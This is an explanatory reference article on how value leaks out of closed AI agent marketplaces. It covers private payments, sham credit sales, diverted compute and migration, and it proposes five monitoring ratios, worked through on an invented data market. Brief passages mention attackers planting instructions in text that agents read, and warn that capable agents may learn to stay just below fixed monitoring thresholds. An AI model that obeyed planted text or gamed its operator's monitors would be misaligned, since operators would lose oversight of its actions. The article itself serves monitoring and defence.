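# Leading Indicators of Leakage from Closed AI Agent Economies

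## What a closed agent economy is and how value leaves it

A closed AI agent economy is a market in which AI agents trade with one another under an operator's rules, usually in an internal credit that the operator exchanges for outside money only within limits. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying or selling, with little step-by-step human direction. Its owner, a person or a company, gives it a goal and a budget, and the agent looks for trading partners, agrees prices and pays. The internal credit is the economy's unit of account. Like a casino chip, it is worth money outside mainly because the operator will exchange it. Leakage occurs when value leaves the economy by a route its rules do not allow.

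In an invented example, a firm runs a marketplace for business data where some agents sell cleaned shipping records. Others buy the records, use them to write demand forecasts, and sell the forecasts. Every price is in credits. The firm keeps a tenth of each sale as its fee and redeems credits at 100 to the dollar, up to 10,000 credits ($100) per owner per month. This redemption service is the conversion window, the official channel for turning internal credit into outside money or goods. The limit protects the firm, which has to supply the dollars, and keeps a burst of machine-speed trading from causing a surge in withdrawals.

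Small working markets of roughly this kind already exist. *EpochX* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace where people and agents post tasks for each other and pay in credits. The platform locks the bounty when someone posts a task and releases it only when the work is accepted. A solver may delegate parts of the task, but the bounties on those parts cannot total more than the original. Anyone who builds a reusable skill earns more credits each time another participant uses it. One task, a pair of promotional videos, paid 50 credits. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment Anthropic ran in December 2025, agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees over one week. Each agent had $100 to spend, and together they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their owners for approval. Anthropic then paid each employee the budget in gift cards, plus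 the value of what they had sold and minus the value of what they had bought. Prices were in dollars, but employees could spend the budget elsewhere only after Anthropic paid it out.

The opposite is an open market, where agents deal freely across companies' systems. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, which presents an open-source simulation of agent markets, treats both as plausible and calls the closed kind "walled gardens".

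### Origin and permeability

The fullest account of how such economies relate to the human one is *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mainly at Google DeepMind. The paper uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which AI agents transact, and it classifies these economies by origin and permeability. Origin is whether the economy was built on purpose or emerged as a side effect of many people adopting agents. Permeability is how far events inside the economy can affect the outside economy, and the reverse.

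The two dimensions, intentionality and permeability, vary independently. An economy built on purpose and completely sealed is a laboratory. An unplanned economy with no walls amounts to AI agents taking part in the ordinary human economy, and the group think present trends lead to a vast, highly permeable economy of this kind. Some separation might also arise without a designer, for instance if people and AI systems find it awkward to transact with each other. The data market in the example is intentional and partly permeable.

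The argument for closing an agent economy is that automated trading can cause harm quickly. Automated trading programs are thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that a crash among far more capable agents could spill into the real economy. A separate currency for agents would give the real economy some insulation. But Tomašev and colleagues also hold that a fully sealed economy "would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, who use ordinary money. The data market's forecasts, for example, depend on shipping records from outside, and few owners would pay to run an agent whose earnings could never turn into money, computing power or a better decision.

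*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) simulates a closed town economy run by 100 agents for 26 simulated weeks. The platform records every transaction in a ledger and conserves money throughout, which allows an exact account of where each margin went. This accounting is exact only because money cannot leave the town, so simulations like this are useful for studying how agents trade but can't show how value leaks out.

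An exchange window can be restricted to varying degrees. The DeepMind group cites a proposed design principle for community currencies, the local moneys that towns or citizens' groups issue alongside the national one. Under this principle, non-transferability, holders cannot exchange the currency at all. The group also cites a milder version that allows exchange up to a fairly low limit, and the 10,000-credit cap is a limit of this kind. The group would also add some human oversight of the exchange.

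An operator can set the cap but not the permeability. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property because it results from human choices but no single actor controls it, so changing it means solving a collective-action problem. In the data market, the operator decides what the window pays, but not whether a stranger offers dollars for credits on a message board, a rival firm opens its own venue, or two owners who know each other settle by bank transfer. Each of these choices also affects everyone else. Once a few dealers quote a price for credits, every owner has a way out, including owners who would never have looked for one. Tomašev and colleagues also tie how insulated a sandbox can be to the share of all economic activity that passes through it. A market can stay fairly separate if it handles a hundredth of the trade in shipping data, but not if it handles half, whatever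 its rules.

The operator of one marketplace has far more power than any single party in the whole economy the group had in mind. It can expel agents, freeze balances and refuse entry, which makes leaving harder. But the operator can act only on what it can see, and most of the decisions listed above happen out of its sight.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends a permeable sandbox in which the operator defines, monitors and gates every input and output. It calls the tension in this design "the leakage problem". The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so is also a possible way out. The paper's main concern here is that dangerous capabilities could escape, which is more serious than lost fees. The same tension applies to money, because an operator who closes a channel to stop a leak also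 loses the value that the channel provides.

### Permitted outflow and the routes out

Operators of closed economies allow plenty of value to leave. When the owner of a forecasting agent redeems 10,000 credits for $100, that is permitted outflow, however large the total across all owners. Whether an outflow counts as leakage depends on the economy's rules, so the same act can be leakage in one economy and permitted in another. Leakage has four main routes.

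**Private payment.** Two agents meet inside the market and their owners settle outside it, so no credits move. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling*, a 2026 analysis of online platforms, gives a simple model of the incentive. The seller pays the platform a fraction of the price on each sale inside it, while a buyer who purchases outside bears a friction cost that changes over time. Even a buyer who has joined the platform may go outside if the deal there is better.

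In the data market, a forecast sells for 5,000 credits, or $50, and the seller pays a $5 fee. If arranging an outside payment costs the buyer the equivalent of $1 in trouble and risk, the seller can offer the forecast privately for $48. The buyer's total cost is then $49 instead of $50, and the seller keeps $48 instead of $45. On a record that sells for 50 cents, the fee is only 5 cents, too little to justify the trouble. Buyers and sellers therefore have the strongest reason to go outside for large sales, and smaller sales follow as outside payments become easier and less risky. Payment systems built for software help make them so. One is x402, an open protocol by which software pays for a web request, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to a currency) on a public blockchain.

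**Sale of credits.** An owner who has reached the monthly redemption cap can sell surplus credits to one who has not. For example, an owner who wants to cash out 20,000 credits finds another who will pay her $150 by bank transfer. Her agent then "buys" an empty file from his for 20,000 credits. He receives 18,000 after the 2,000-credit fee and redeems them over two months for $180. She has cashed out past the cap at a discount, he has made $30, and the operator has paid out dollars that the cap was meant to hold back.

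None of this appears as a loss in the ledger. If the market began the month with a million credits, issued 50,000 and redeemed 40,000, then 1,010,000 remain, including the operator's fee balance, whether or not the empty file changed hands. A market that pays when the buyer accepts the work is similarly vulnerable, since a colluding buyer can accept anything. Records of how the work was done would help expose such trades, and EpochX keeps execution traces for its tasks.

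**Using the market's compute for outside work.** Agents need computing power, which an operator often supplies or sells for credits at a favourable rate. An owner can then use an agent to do work for a client outside the market. The value of that computing power leaves in the finished work, even if no balances change.

In a **departure**, the owner moves the agent to another venue. The number of venues is growing. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* reported on a cryptocurrency exchange's new marketplace where agents hire each other and settle payments on their own. A later revision of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a cluster of agent-work sites that appeared in early 2026, including ClawTasks, Clawlancer and WORQ, which offer bounties, escrow (a third party holding the payment until delivery) or delegation from agent to agent.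 According to the paper, these sites are more fragile than mature human gig platforms because new agents enter cheaply, checks are few and reputation systems are young. That fragility gives members of an established closed market some reason to stay.

Agents can often leave without breaking the rules, in which case the economy loses business but nothing has leaked. Leakage occurs when a departing agent takes something the rules restrict to the inside, such as data under an inside-only licence or customers it may not serve elsewhere. Agents also differ from human sellers because their owners can copy them, so one copy can work outside while the original keeps trading inside and shows no sign of leaving. The DeepMind group favour, with good reason, open standards and identifiers that agents can carry between platforms, and they regard walled gardens as a danger to avoid. But an agent with a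 portable record has less to lose by leaving, which makes it harder for an operator to keep value in.

### Leading, coincident and lagging signals

An operator cannot see a bank transfer between two other people, but it can monitor aggregates. A leading signal changes before the leakage it indicates, a coincident signal changes during it, and a lagging signal changes after it. Suppose owners in the data market begin paying each other privately on 10 May. Messages in late April in which their agents asked one another for outside payment addresses would be a leading signal. A drop in sales of the most expensive forecasts in the week of 10 May would be coincident, and a fall in fee income that the firm's accountant finds in the June accounts would be lagging.

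Five aggregate measures might give early warning of a leak, and each route out suggests at least one of them. Sale of credits should show up in conversion demand (how much owners ask to redeem) and in the price gap between credits inside and outside. Private payment should show up in payment references (mentions of outside payment in agents' messages). Diverted processing should show up as unexplained compute, and departure as migration to open venues. Whether these measures do move before the leak has to be tested, and the example above assumes they do only for illustration.

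Value starts to leak before the loss appears in the accounts. A coincident signal gives no advance warning of the leak, but it may still appear weeks before the accounts show the loss. That is often early enough for an operator. The accounts lag because credits can balance perfectly while dollars drain away, as the sham file showed. Fee income also falls for harmless reasons, so one poor month is weak evidence of a leak.

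Delay in noticing leakage does more harm among agents than among people. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible and guardrails have to be in place beforehand. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose graded circuit breakers, ranging from higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents or sub-markets to a pause on all non-essential activity. An operator who notices leakage early can use the milder measures, but one who learns of it from the quarterly accounts may have only the pause left, which also stops honest trade.

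They also warn that capable agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed threshold. They therefore want monitors that change over time and whose triggers stay hidden from participants. Similarly, an early-warning signal that works while nobody knows about it may stop working once the operator publicly acts on it.

### What direct evidence exists

The natural test would be to track leakage from a real closed agent economy over time, alongside the five aggregates. No such data appear to have been published. Operators may keep private records, but they have little commercial reason to disclose how much value leaks out.

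The published accounts of working markets do not report on leakage. Wang and colleagues describe their evidence on EpochX as case-based and present individual tasks, with no figures on outflow. A link between EpochX credits and stablecoins is still only planned. Project Deal produced careful results on prices, satisfaction and the advantage of owners with stronger models. It was unlikely to show leakage because it ran for one week among colleagues in the same office, who traded with a gifted budget and had no fee worth avoiding. Some markets also lack basic tools for tracking transactions. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), a study of the Agentverse platform, reports that the marketplace has a payment protocol and shows interaction counts and star ratings, but gives developers no dashboard of earnings or past transactions. Agent owners there would struggle to track their own income,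 and leakage would be even harder to measure.

Far more data are available on open agent economies than on closed ones. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) covers 386,665 registered agent identities across 26 blockchains and 11.64 million x402 settlements in 30 days on one of them, Base. These records show money arriving at an outside address but not where the customer came from, so they can't distinguish a payment that leaked from a closed market from any other payment. The settlement counts may also be inflated, since Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that an interested party can manufacture settlements almost for free.

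The evidence on early warning must therefore be indirect, and each kind has its own weakness. Economic models can predict which quantity should move first, given assumptions about what agents want and know. Human analogues have long records with dated failures, which agent markets lack. Examples include governments defending an exchange rate, platforms whose users deal privately, and online games whose players sell the game's currency for cash. However, people act more slowly than software and cannot copy themselves. Public payment ledgers cover real agents, but only the side of a trade that happens outside the closed economy. Incident reports describe real agents doing forbidden things with real resources, but they usually omit how many similar cases went unnoticed and how often the same warning signs appeared without an incident.

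## Five candidate signals and how to compute them

Each of the five aggregates is the ratio of a quantity that leakage should change to a measure of the surrounding activity. The formulas and the innocent causes listed with them were devised for this reference and don't come from a published standard. The calculations use the invented data market, where in April agents sell 6,000 shipping records at 50 credits each and 100 forecasts at 5,000 credits each, for a turnover of 800,000 credits.

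### Conversion demand

Conversion demand measures how much of the money circulating inside the market owners want to take out.

*Conversion demand = credits that owners ask to redeem ÷ credits spent on trades inside, over the same period*

In April, owners redeem 40,000 credits, which is 5% of the 800,000-credit turnover. One owner who has reached her monthly cap asks to redeem another 20,000, and the operator refuses. Conversion demand includes refused requests, so it is 60,000 ÷ 800,000, or 7.5%. Payouts alone would understate demand because the cap limits them. Owners who know about the cap may also stop asking, so the operator should record how many reach it each month.

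In May she sells those 20,000 credits privately for $150, disguised as the sale of an empty file, and stops asking the operator for extra money. The buyer redeems 10,000 credits that month, the most the cap allows, and the sham sale adds 20,000 credits to turnover. Payouts are now 50,000 out of 820,000, or 6.1%. No refused requests remain, so conversion demand is also 6.1%, down from 7.5%. Conversion demand therefore fell in the month the leak began, while payouts rose, so an operator needs to track both. It also helps to divide by the million or so credits outstanding, because sham sales don't change that total. Whether demand normally builds up before owners find another way out is a question for economic models.

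The operator can compute the ratio daily from its ledger and its log of redemption requests. But the cap resets monthly, so owners who want the maximum will redeem in the first few days. The figure for 2 May is therefore comparable with the figure for 2 April, but not with the one for 28 April.

Several harmless events would raise conversion demand. Owners may redeem just before their cloud bills are due, or on the day they pay their staff. If the operator announces that the cap will halve in June, owners will redeem in May instead of waiting until summer. After a good March for forecast sales, sellers will redeem their earnings in April, when trade may have returned to normal. In a market this small, one owner closing her business could move the ratio by several points.

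### The price gap

The price gap compares what a credit or a good costs outside with its price under the operator's rules.

*Price gap = (outside price − official price) ÷ official price*

The private deal above paid 0.75 cents per credit against the official one cent, a gap of −25%. Not all of that discount reflects pressure to leave. After the platform's fee, the buyer can redeem the credits for only $180. He would break even at 0.9 cents per credit, so the fee alone explains a gap of −10%. The other 15 points compensate him for the two-month wait, his trouble and the risk that the operator catches him. If the operator raised its fee to 15%, the gap would probably widen by about five points even if nobody were more eager to leave.

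The risk of fraud has a similar effect. Suppose one in ten sellers of credits takes the money and never delivers. A buyer who would end up with $180 if all went well now expects $162 on average. His break-even price drops to 0.81 cents, which puts the gap at −19% before any profit. News of a fraud could widen the gap within hours.

Thin trading is the other main source of noise. If three people quote prices in a week, at 0.85, 0.80 and 0.50 cents, the average gives a gap of −28% and the median gives −20%. The median is safer. A week with no quotes should count as missing data rather than as a gap of zero, which would mean that inside and outside prices agreed.

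The gap can also be positive. If the operator limits how many credits owners may buy, someone who needs more might pay 1.2 cents outside. That is a sign of pressure to get in, although the private sale may still break the rules.

Goods also have a price gap, which is −4% when a $50 forecast sells privately for $48. The seller gains only if the price is above the $45 she would keep inside, and the buyer gains only if it is below $49, so every private deal between them has a gap between −10% and −2%. The gap is −4% whether one forecast or a thousand sell privately at $48, so it shows how buyers and sellers split the saved fee but indicates little about how much value has left. It also changes when the goods differ, for example when the outside forecast comes from a cheaper model or lacks the platform's promise to hold payment until delivery.

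The operator doesn't own outside price data, so it has to collect quotes from message boards, dealers and rival venues. Most of these will be asking prices, which may differ from what people actually pay. The operator can compute the gap between inside and outside prices daily if a dealer posts a standing offer. When owners arrange deals by private message, it may find no outside price, even if leakage is high.

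### Payment references

Agents that plan to settle outside have to tell each other how to pay. The signal counts the conversations in which they do.

*Payment reference rate = conversations between trading agents that mention a means of paying outside ÷ all conversations between trading agents*

The rate is better measured per conversation than per message, because one agent that repeats its wallet address 500 times would otherwise look like many agents. Where agents talk through the platform, the operator has the text and can update the rate hourly. The operator can't see a pair's messages after they move to another channel, and the pair needs to swap contact details only once to do so.

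The main difficulty is telling a real offer from an innocent mention. This is especially hard in the data market, because shipping records often contain invoices with bank details, so an agent that quotes a record to query it also mentions a means of payment. An agent may also quote the rule against outside payment, or describe how a shipping line pays its port fees. Spam adds more false matches. Tomašev and colleagues describe traps in which an attacker plants text in a web page or shared database so that an agent will read it as an instruction. A planted payment demand would raise the rate each time an agent repeated it, even if no agent obeyed it.

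A graded scale would help. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 public tools that let AI agents read from or act on other systems. The study graded the servers that package these tools by how far they can handle payments. From lowest to highest, the grades are no payment function, viewing payment information, creating a payment link, paying through a third party, and paying directly. In the data market, an agent that quotes an invoice would get the information grade, and one that sends a payment link would rank one grade higher. Counting only links, addresses and direct requests would exclude many of the quoted documents.

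Sorting by grade still produces errors. Stein used a language model to assign the payment grades, and six human validators agreed with it 83% of the time. Their kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even modest error rates matter when real offers are rare. Suppose the data market's agents hold 12,000 conversations in April, and 24 contain a real offer to pay outside the market. A filter that catches 90% of real offers and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations will flag about 22 real offers and 120 innocent conversations. The measured rate is 1.2%, but only about 15% of the flagged conversations contain a real offer. If the number of real offers doubles, the measured rate rises only to about 1.4%. Having people check a sample of the flagged conversations each week would show the change far more clearly than the measured rate.

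### Unexplained compute

Where the operator supplies the computing power, this signal compares what the meters record with what the work inside should have needed.

*Unexplained compute = (metered use − normal use for the tasks logged) ÷ metered use*

To find normal use, the operator multiplies the number of tasks of each type by the amount that type usually takes. In April the meters show 1,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU is the specialised chip that runs most AI models. If a forecast normally takes 6 hours and a record takes 0.05 hours, 100 forecasts and 6,000 records account for 900 hours. The remaining 100 hours are 10% of the total. Some of that is ordinary overhead, such as agents searching for customers, so a change in the percentage is more informative than its level.

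Because the signal is the small difference between two large numbers, minor disturbances move it a lot:

| What happens, with no diversion | Metered hours | Hours explained | Unexplained compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| April as measured | 1,000 | 900 | 10% |
| The meters read 5% too high | 1,050 | 900 | 14% |
| One forecast in five fails and runs twice | 1,120 | 900 | 20% |
| A new model needs 7.5 hours per forecast | 1,150 | 900 | 22% |

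The operator can log retries separately and update its figures for normal use whenever a new model arrives. But if it recalculates those figures every month from the latest totals, an owner can divert a little more compute each month and the diverted hours will be counted as normal. It is better to measure normal use on test tasks that the operator runs itself.

The same formula works with electricity in place of GPU-hours, which is useful when an operator can read a building's power meter but not the usage of each chip. Electricity data can cause different false alarms, because cooling takes more power in hot weather and idle machines still draw some. Electricity figures may also arrive only with the monthly bill, while metering software can report chip use every minute.

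Operators who rent computing power must get the readings from their cloud supplier. If owners run agents on their own machines, nobody has a total to compare with the task log, though the owners are then using their own resources and not the operator's. A careful owner can also defeat the measure by listing a forecast inside the market, buying it with a second agent that he controls, and using the six hours to do a client's work. Every hour then matches a logged task, so the operator would have to inspect the work itself to find the diversion.

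### The migration rate

The migration rate tracks agents that stop trading inside the closed economy and appear elsewhere. An agent is active in a period if it completes at least one trade.

*Migration rate = agents active inside last period that are inactive inside and active outside this period ÷ agents active inside last period*

Suppose 400 agents trade in the data market in April. In May, 60 of them make no trades there, and the operator finds 12 of those 60 trading at an outside venue. The migration rate is 12 ÷ 400, or 3%. The other 48 may have shut down, changed their names or moved somewhere the operator can't see, so the true rate could be as high as 15%.

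The operator's own records cover activity inside the economy, but data on outside activity belongs to other venues, some of which publish nothing. To match the two, the operator needs an identifier that stays with the agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose a cryptographic identifier for each agent, tied to its owner's verified legal identity and extended to any agents it creates. Without one, the operator has to match names, descriptions or payment addresses, and matching by name would count two unrelated agents called "FreightBot" as one migrant.

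Copying and re-creating agents causes more serious errors. Tomašev and colleagues point out that owners can also delete agents and start them again, or have them work through proxies and sub-agents. An owner who replaces her agent after an update produces an apparent departure and an apparent arrival. If the replacement also trades elsewhere under the old name, the operator records a migration that never happened. If a copy works outside while the original keeps trading inside, the rate doesn't change. Counting owners as well as agents reduces both errors, and the operator can track the share of owners inside the economy who have any agent active outside it.

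Two other innocent causes of apparent migration are likely. If the data market goes offline for part of May, owners will send their agents elsewhere until it returns. Some agents have also always traded at several venues. If 5 of the 12 apparent migrants were already active outside in April and had nothing to sell inside in May, only 7 have moved, and the rate falls from 3% to 1.75%. This is easy to correct by excluding agents that were active at both venues in the earlier period.

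This signal can't usefully be computed much more often than monthly, because a weekly version would count any agent that was inactive for a week as gone. The rate also includes departures that break no rule, so it measures the conditions for leakage more than leakage itself.

### Why the denominators matter

Suppose that by October the data market has twice as many owners, agents, trades and computing hours as in April, and that everyone behaves as before.

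| Signal | Raw count, April | Raw count, October | Ratio, both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion demand | 60,000 credits requested | 120,000 | 7.5% |
| Payment references | 141 conversations flagged | 282 | 1.2% |
| Unexplained compute | 100 hours | 200 | 10% |
| Migration rate | 12 agents | 24 | 3% |

Growth alone would set off four alarms for an operator watching the counts. It would also double the number of people advertising credits outside, but it would not affect the price gap, which compares two prices.

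Agent activity has grown fast enough for this to matter. Stein counted 47 servers with tools that can execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold rise, and presents the growth as an early sign of autonomous payments. But the total number of public tools rose 36-fold over the same period, from about 4,888 to 177,000. The comparison is rough because a server is a package that can hold many tools, though it suggests that payment servers grew about as fast as public tools overall.

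Dividing by activity introduces its own errors. If turnover halved to 400,000 credits in a holiday month while owners redeemed as usual, conversion demand would double to 15%. Private payments also raise the ratio by taking sales out of turnover, even if redemption requests don't increase. Agents can inflate denominators too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may flood a market with rapid requests and brute-force haggling when each extra action uses almost no resources. If such haggling quadrupled the number of conversations, the share with a real offer of outside payment would fall by three quarters, even if just as many agents were arranging private deals. Publishing the numerator and denominator with each ratio would show which of them had changed.

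A change in who takes part can shift a ratio even when nobody changes behaviour. Suppose established owners ask to redeem 6% of what they trade, and new owners ask to redeem 12% because they want to check that the exchange works. If new owners' share of trade rises from 10% to 40%, overall conversion demand rises from 6.6% to 8.4%. Computing conversion demand separately for each group of owners who joined in the same period removes this effect.

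Official surveys have the same weakness. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports the fourth survey of AI use by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, but the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents. Those firms chose to take part, so the figure does not describe the whole sector.

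### Published proposals for monitoring agents

Researchers and regulators have drawn up other lists of indicators, mostly to track adoption or protect financial stability. None of these lists was designed to measure leakage from a closed market, but several of the indicators on them would improve the five signals.

For agents in finance, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated their activity is in particular markets or time windows, how correlated their actions are, and early signs of payment stress caused by agents. Agents' share of transactions is of little use inside a closed agent economy, where agents make nearly every trade. Concentration is useful because a rise in conversion demand spread across many owners is stronger evidence of a general wish to leave than the same rise from one owner. In April, a single owner in the data market made half the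 redemption requests, 30,000 credits out of 60,000. Without her, conversion demand would have been 3.75%.

Correlation in timing helps to distinguish a slow leak from a run. Stein cites the fear of "agent bank runs", in which many financial agents automatically withdraw money at the same moment. In the data market, redemption requests would cluster within a few hours during a run and rise gradually over weeks during a leak.

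Stein also compares four sources of data on what agents do. Public tool repositories and company websites give early notice. Interviews and surveys are precise but can lag by months or years. Usage records from AI companies can cover a great deal of activity, but only after it happens and only if the companies share them. For example, a connector for the cryptocurrency firm Coinbase's agent payment wallet appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2025, and the official version followed in April. Surveys had still not picked up agent wallets when Stein wrote. An operator could similarly watch repositories for new tools that connect agents to rival venues or outside wallets. That would show which exits exist, but not whether anyone uses them.

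The method's limits also apply to an operator. Stein's usage figures count downloads, which may never lead to a payment, and cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the data. On one of the two registries, 1% of servers account for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying a few popular servers would distort the totals. General-purpose tools made up half of downloads by the end of the period, and an agent that can operate a web browser can open a payment page without a payment tool. Stein expects the approach to stop working if agents start building their own tools as needed.

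In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues list triggers for circuit breakers, including a rapid rise in the frequency of trades between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which the network produces new tools. All three are designed to catch sudden cascades or jumps in collective ability. Trade frequency and tool production would also rise in any healthy, fast-growing market. Resource share is the closest to unexplained compute, but a group could dominate the computing supply with fully logged, permitted work, or divert a small amount without standing out.

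The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) contains the most developed official list of indicators. It separates direct indicators, which measure a weakness itself, from proxies, which give indirect evidence of it. For AI adoption, the share of institutions using AI for a given purpose is a direct indicator, while AI patent filings and AI-related job roles are proxies. All five leakage signals are proxies by this standard, since none measures the value that has left. A price gap computed from completed outside sales of credits comes closest to a direct indicator, because those sales are themselves the breach.

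The Board found no direct indicator of the risk that AI systems push markets in the same direction. One of its proxies is the number of institutions that rely on each widely used model. The Board also cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, which links ChatGPT outages to changes in share trading volume, price variation and the spread between buying and selling prices. In the data market, if 300 of the 400 agents ran on one supplier's model, an outage there would cut turnover, trigger retries and send some owners to other venues. Conversion demand, unexplained compute and migration could all rise because of one harmless event. The number of agents on each model is therefore worth recording, because signals that rise together are weaker evidence than they appear when they share a cause.

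Inconsistent definitions are another obstacle. The Board reports that some firms label a bought-in model they have modified as "third-party" and others as "internally developed", which makes their answers hard to compare. Migration or payment references would be similarly hard to compare if two operators defined an active agent or a separate conversation differently.

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture agents' role in the economy, because the relevant figures come from separate fields of statistics. It proposes a matrix of AI investment, adoption by firms, robot installations, data-centre electricity demand and labour-market projections. The case for using several measures also applies to leakage, but these particular measures are too broad to detect it. For example, national data-centre electricity demand can't show that one owner is using a marketplace's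 chips for outside clients.

Official monitoring is also too slow to help an operator. The Board's survey drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. The Bank of England and FCA survey runs every two years. Work on agents is more recent. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee, which watches for risks to the whole British financial system, asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets. Sarah Breeden's letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), describes simulations that the Bank is developing with foreign counterparts to learn when trading agents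 might herd. She also reports that financial firms had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that would pose a risk to the system.

Later official guidance is more about managing agents than measuring them. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) describes the FSB's October 2026 recommendations, which cover board oversight, risk assessment and the choice of technology. In the same month, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that three American regulators were asking banks how they monitor agents' actions and whether they can track and audit agents' decisions. Measuring unexplained compute requires records of what agents did, because an operator can't identify the unexplained hours until it has accounted for the others.

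## What economic models say about which signal moves first

Economic models of leakage assume that a buyer and a seller weigh the fee they would save by paying privately against the trouble and risk of dealing outside the economy. The order in which warning signals move depends on which of these changes first.

Xie and Zhu (2022), in *Platform Leakage*, write out the choice for a Chinese cargo-delivery app that charges some drivers a commission and charges customers nothing. If a job costs *p* and the app takes a share *γ*, the pair saves *γp* by dealing privately and loses any coupon *s* that the customer would have used. The driver has the trouble of proposing the deal and collecting the money. The customer can no longer follow the delivery in the app and may have no help if the goods arrive damaged. If the two value money equally, the condition for leaving is:

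*γp − s > driver's cost of dealing privately + customer's cost of dealing privately*

The driver's discount to the customer doesn't appear in the condition because it only moves money between them. It still has to be large enough to persuade the customer, and Xie and Zhu estimate that the average pair split the saved commission roughly in half.

Xie and Zhu estimate the typical cost of dealing privately at about ¥21.6 ($3). The average commission was ¥16.5, so most pairs had no reason to leave the app. With a 15% commission, the saving from leaving reaches ¥21.6 on a job of about ¥144. The model gives each job a likelihood of leaving, so some cheaper jobs leave too. The cost of dealing privately was about ¥6 lower when the customer had chosen to pay in cash, which they interpret as the value that pairs put on the app's escrow service.

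### Why large trades leave first

Suppose a market charges a 10% fee, and dealing privately costs each pair a fixed 5 credits. Only trades above 50 credits are then worth moving. In a month, agents make 900 trades of 10 credits and 100 trades of 80 credits, for a turnover of 17,000 credits. Once private payment becomes possible, the 100 large trades leave. The number of trades falls by 10%, but turnover and the operator's fee income both fall by 47%.

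When the largest trades leave the economy, an operator who counts trades might think it was a slow month. Average trade size is a better guide, since it drops from 17 credits to 10 in this example. Counting conversations that mention outside payment has the same problem. If 100 conversations in 1,000 mention it, the rate is 10%, but those conversations concern nearly half the money. Weighting each conversation by the value under discussion would show that larger share.

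Now let every trade grow in the same proportion while the cost of leaving stays at 5 credits:

| Trade sizes compared with the example | Small trade | Large trade | Trades that leave | Share of value that leaves | Fee income left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 40 | None | 0% | 850 |
| Same | 10 | 80 | 100 | 47% | 900 |
| Four times | 40 | 320 | 100 | 47% | 3,600 |
| Six times | 60 | 480 | 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

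Fee income rises from each row to the next until it disappears, so the accounts would look healthy right before the collapse. Between the first two rows, trade doubles but fee income grows by only 6%, because the large trades have left. After that, income grows as fast as trade until the small trades pass 50 credits. In a real market, trades come in many sizes, so the fall would be less abrupt, but it would still be steep if many trades were just below the threshold.

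This happens only if the growth is real. If prices doubled only because credits had lost half their value, the cost of leaving, measured in credits, would double too, and no more trades would leave than before.

The risk of non-payment changes the result, because it often grows with the size of the trade. If a private partner fails to pay with probability *q*, the fee is *f* and the fixed cost is *k*, a trade of size *p* leaves only when *(f − q)p > k*. With a 4% risk of non-payment, the threshold in the example rises from 50 credits to about 83, so the 80-credit trades stay. When the risk is higher than the fee, no trade is large enough to leave.

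Xie and Zhu found something similar in some kinds of job. Drivers on cash jobs were less likely to take the job off the app as the price rose, perhaps because they feared the customer wouldn't pay. For furniture and intercity jobs, a higher commission did not push drivers and customers off the app as it usually does, probably because drivers wanted the app's help with disputes. So the prediction that large trades leave first holds only for goods that are easy to check and safe to pay for.

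The example also assumes that everyone has the same cost of leaving. Hagiu and Wright (2024) drop that assumption in *Marketplace Leakage*. In their model, some buyers find it more inconvenient than others to purchase directly, and sellers offer a lower price outside the marketplace to attract those who mind least. The result is partial leakage, in which some buyers leave and others stay even though all face the same prices.

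In a simplified model, suppose buyers' costs of leaving are spread evenly from 0 to 10 credits, and a seller privately offers an 80-credit forecast at a discount of *d* credits. A share *d*/10 of buyers will accept. The seller saves the 8-credit fee but gives up *d*, so she gains 8 − *d* credits on each private sale. Her total gain is largest when *d* is 4, and 40% of buyers leave at that discount.

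The operator could reduce leakage by cutting its fee, but it may not want to cut it by much. In the simplified version, with 100 such sales and an inside price that stays at 80 credits, a 10% fee leaves 60 buyers and earns 480 credits. A 12.5% fee leaves 50 buyers and earns 500, and a 15% fee leaves 40 and earns 480. The most profitable fee is therefore 12.5%, at which half the buyers leave. An operator in this position should expect some leakage at all times, so its warning signals will normally be above zero, and changes from that normal level are more informative than the level itself.

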